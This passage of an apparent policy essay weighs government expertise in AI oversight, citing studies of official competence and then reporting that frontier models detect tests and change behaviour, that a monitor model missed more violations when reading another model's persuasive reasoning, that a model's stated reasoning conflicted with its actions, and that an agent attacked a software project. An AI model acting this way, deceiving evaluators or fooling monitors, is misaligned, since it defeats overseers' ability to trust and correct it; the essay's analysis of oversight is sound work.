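- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The letter can't have been the only source of these principles. Burnham had already said in September that AI would be at the top of Britain's agenda for the G20, and Byrne's committee had published similar principles about a fortnight before the hearing. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. A cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, which he thought AI had assisted, had forced services offline the week before.

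Burnham credited AISI, other leaders and the companies, according to Byrne's transcript. He told MPs that some people in the AI laboratories had called for intervention and that "even they are becoming worried". Their agreement probably made the announcement easier, because he could warn of danger without the companies contradicting him. But the companies could still oppose a rule that enforces a general principle they support.

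Because AISI existed, Burnham was able to publish an independent assessment within a day of receiving it, promise that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and offer its expertise to other countries. These were AISI's most visible contributions. A reasonable guess is that AISI influenced the timing and confidence of his warning more than the wording of the principles.

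MPs could test that guess by asking for AISI's earlier briefings and the drafts of the principles. If the part about independent checks was added after AISI commented, or stayed in after a company objected, the case that AISI influenced the principles would be much stronger. Ministers' next decisions will also be evidence. Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but days later the business secretary refused to make testing before release a legal requirement. The third principle therefore still depends largely on the companies' consent.

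### Evidence that competent officials get better results

Two cases from one institute can't show whether expertise generally improves government. The best evidence comes from work whose results economists can count.

In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (2020), Francesco Decarolis and four colleagues studied US federal contracts for services and building works. They measured each office's competence from a survey of federal employees about their own workplaces, then compared it with how the office's contracts turned out. A simple comparison could mislead, because good staff may choose offices with easy contracts. They therefore used the deaths of certain employees to isolate changes in competence that were unrelated to an office's contracts.

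An increase of one standard deviation in an office's competence, roughly the step from average to better than five in six offices, cut days of delay by about 23 per cent, cost overruns by about 29 per cent and the number of renegotiations by half. If every office had matched NASA, which was in the top tenth for competence, the government would have avoided 4.8 million days of delay and $6.7 billion in overruns over the period studied. Cooperation within the office seemed to explain much of the effect, which suggests that an AI unit can't rely on a few brilliant recruits who work separately.

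Research in other countries supports this. Michael Best, Jonas Hjort and David Szakonyi (2023) examined 16 million public purchases in Russia and attributed 39 per cent of the variation in prices for near-identical goods to the officials and organisations doing the buying. In Nigeria, Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger (2018) studied about 4,700 government projects. Organisations that gave officials one standard deviation more autonomy completed 18 per cent more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer. The Nigerian result is a correlation, but it fits Pahlka's complaint about managers who make engineers justify every decision.

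These officials were buying things or managing projects, and could see within months whether a delivery was late. An AI overseer may wait years for a failure serious enough to show that it missed something. Contractors also generally want to finish the job and be paid, whereas a developer may gain from hiding a fault. Competence likely helps in AI oversight too, but because of these differences, a 29 per cent reduction in overruns can't be turned into a number of AI accidents prevented.

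Bank supervision is a closer comparison. The largest banks in each US Federal Reserve district receive extra attention from supervisors. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) compared these banks with banks of similar size that were not among the largest in their own districts. The closely watched banks held less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. The comparison is limited because the study measured supervisors' attention rather than their skill, and because bank supervisors can learn from long records of losses. Still, the study shows that officials can reduce risk in an industry even when the people they oversee understand the business better than they do.

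### Systems that outgrow their overseers

All these officials could understand what they were checking. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that oversight depends on this understanding and that frontier AI is starting to take it away. Rost contrasts frontier AI with COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The COMPAS formula is a trade secret, so a court could solve much of the problem by ordering its disclosure and asking a statistician to read it. But a frontier model can detect a test and change its behaviour, and Rost argues that even full access to the model's weights and training records doesn't solve that problem.

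Rost compares six oversight arrangements, including AISI, all of which he rated himself. He acknowledges that he can't tell from this sample whether oversight is weaker at the frontier because the systems are more capable or because the institutions are younger and mostly voluntary.

ai-monitor's account of the November letter provides some direct evidence for his argument. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 per cent of known rule violations when it checked only another model's behaviour, but 51 per cent when it could also read that model's written reasoning. More information made the checking worse, perhaps because the reasoning contained persuasive excuses like those Järviniemi and colleagues found.

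People can't easily take over the checking. An automated monitor at Anthropic had flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work, and staff had read about 50 of them. If 100 of those records showed serious misconduct, a random sample of 50 would have about a 5 per cent chance of including one. Staff presumably read the most worrying records, but then they depend on software to rank the records correctly.

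#### Talking to builders and being able to build

This weakens the case for some kinds of government expertise more than others. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish people who can discuss a field fluently with its practitioners from people who can do the work. Collins had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, but he could not have built a detector. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a physicist each answered seven questions about the field, and nine other physicists tried to tell which answers were the physicist's. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins's.

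An official with the kind of knowledge Collins describes can do a good deal of oversight. She can ask an engineer why a test stopped early, notice an evasive answer, and explain a dispute to a minister. But she learns mostly from the people who build the models, so she will tend to share their mistakes. If a model deceives the company's researchers, she won't find out by talking to them.

Officials who can build their own tests can also check a model's answers against its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with Mythos 5 by building situations in which they could compare the two, and found that they conflicted. The researchers didn't need to understand everything inside the model, and officials can use such checks even on a system more capable than they are. Officials don't have to train a frontier model themselves, but they need enough engineering skill to design an experiment the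 developer hasn't already run.

If a model recognises most tests, even skilled testers can treat its good behaviour only as weak evidence of safety, though bad behaviour is still strong evidence of danger. As models improve, testers will be able to reassure ministers less often, and may have to report that no available test can show whether a model is safe. De Zoete and Burnikell came close to saying this in their letter. Such a warning is still useful, particularly where the law requires the developer to prove that a model is safe.

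Some protections also work even if no one understands the model. A network without internet access would have prevented the attack on the software project in July, and a cautious maintainer stopped it without knowing how Mythos 5 reasoned. Experts still have to set up such barriers and keep testing them, because a more capable agent may get past them.

The argument that AI systems will outgrow their overseers is a strong reason not to rely on passed tests, but a much weaker reason not to employ experts. It would become a stronger reason not to employ them if AI systems began to design their successors with little human help. Officials would then learn less from talking to a company's staff, because the staff would know less about what they had made. A government unit would depend more on people who can build their own experiments, whom AI companies pay the most to hire.
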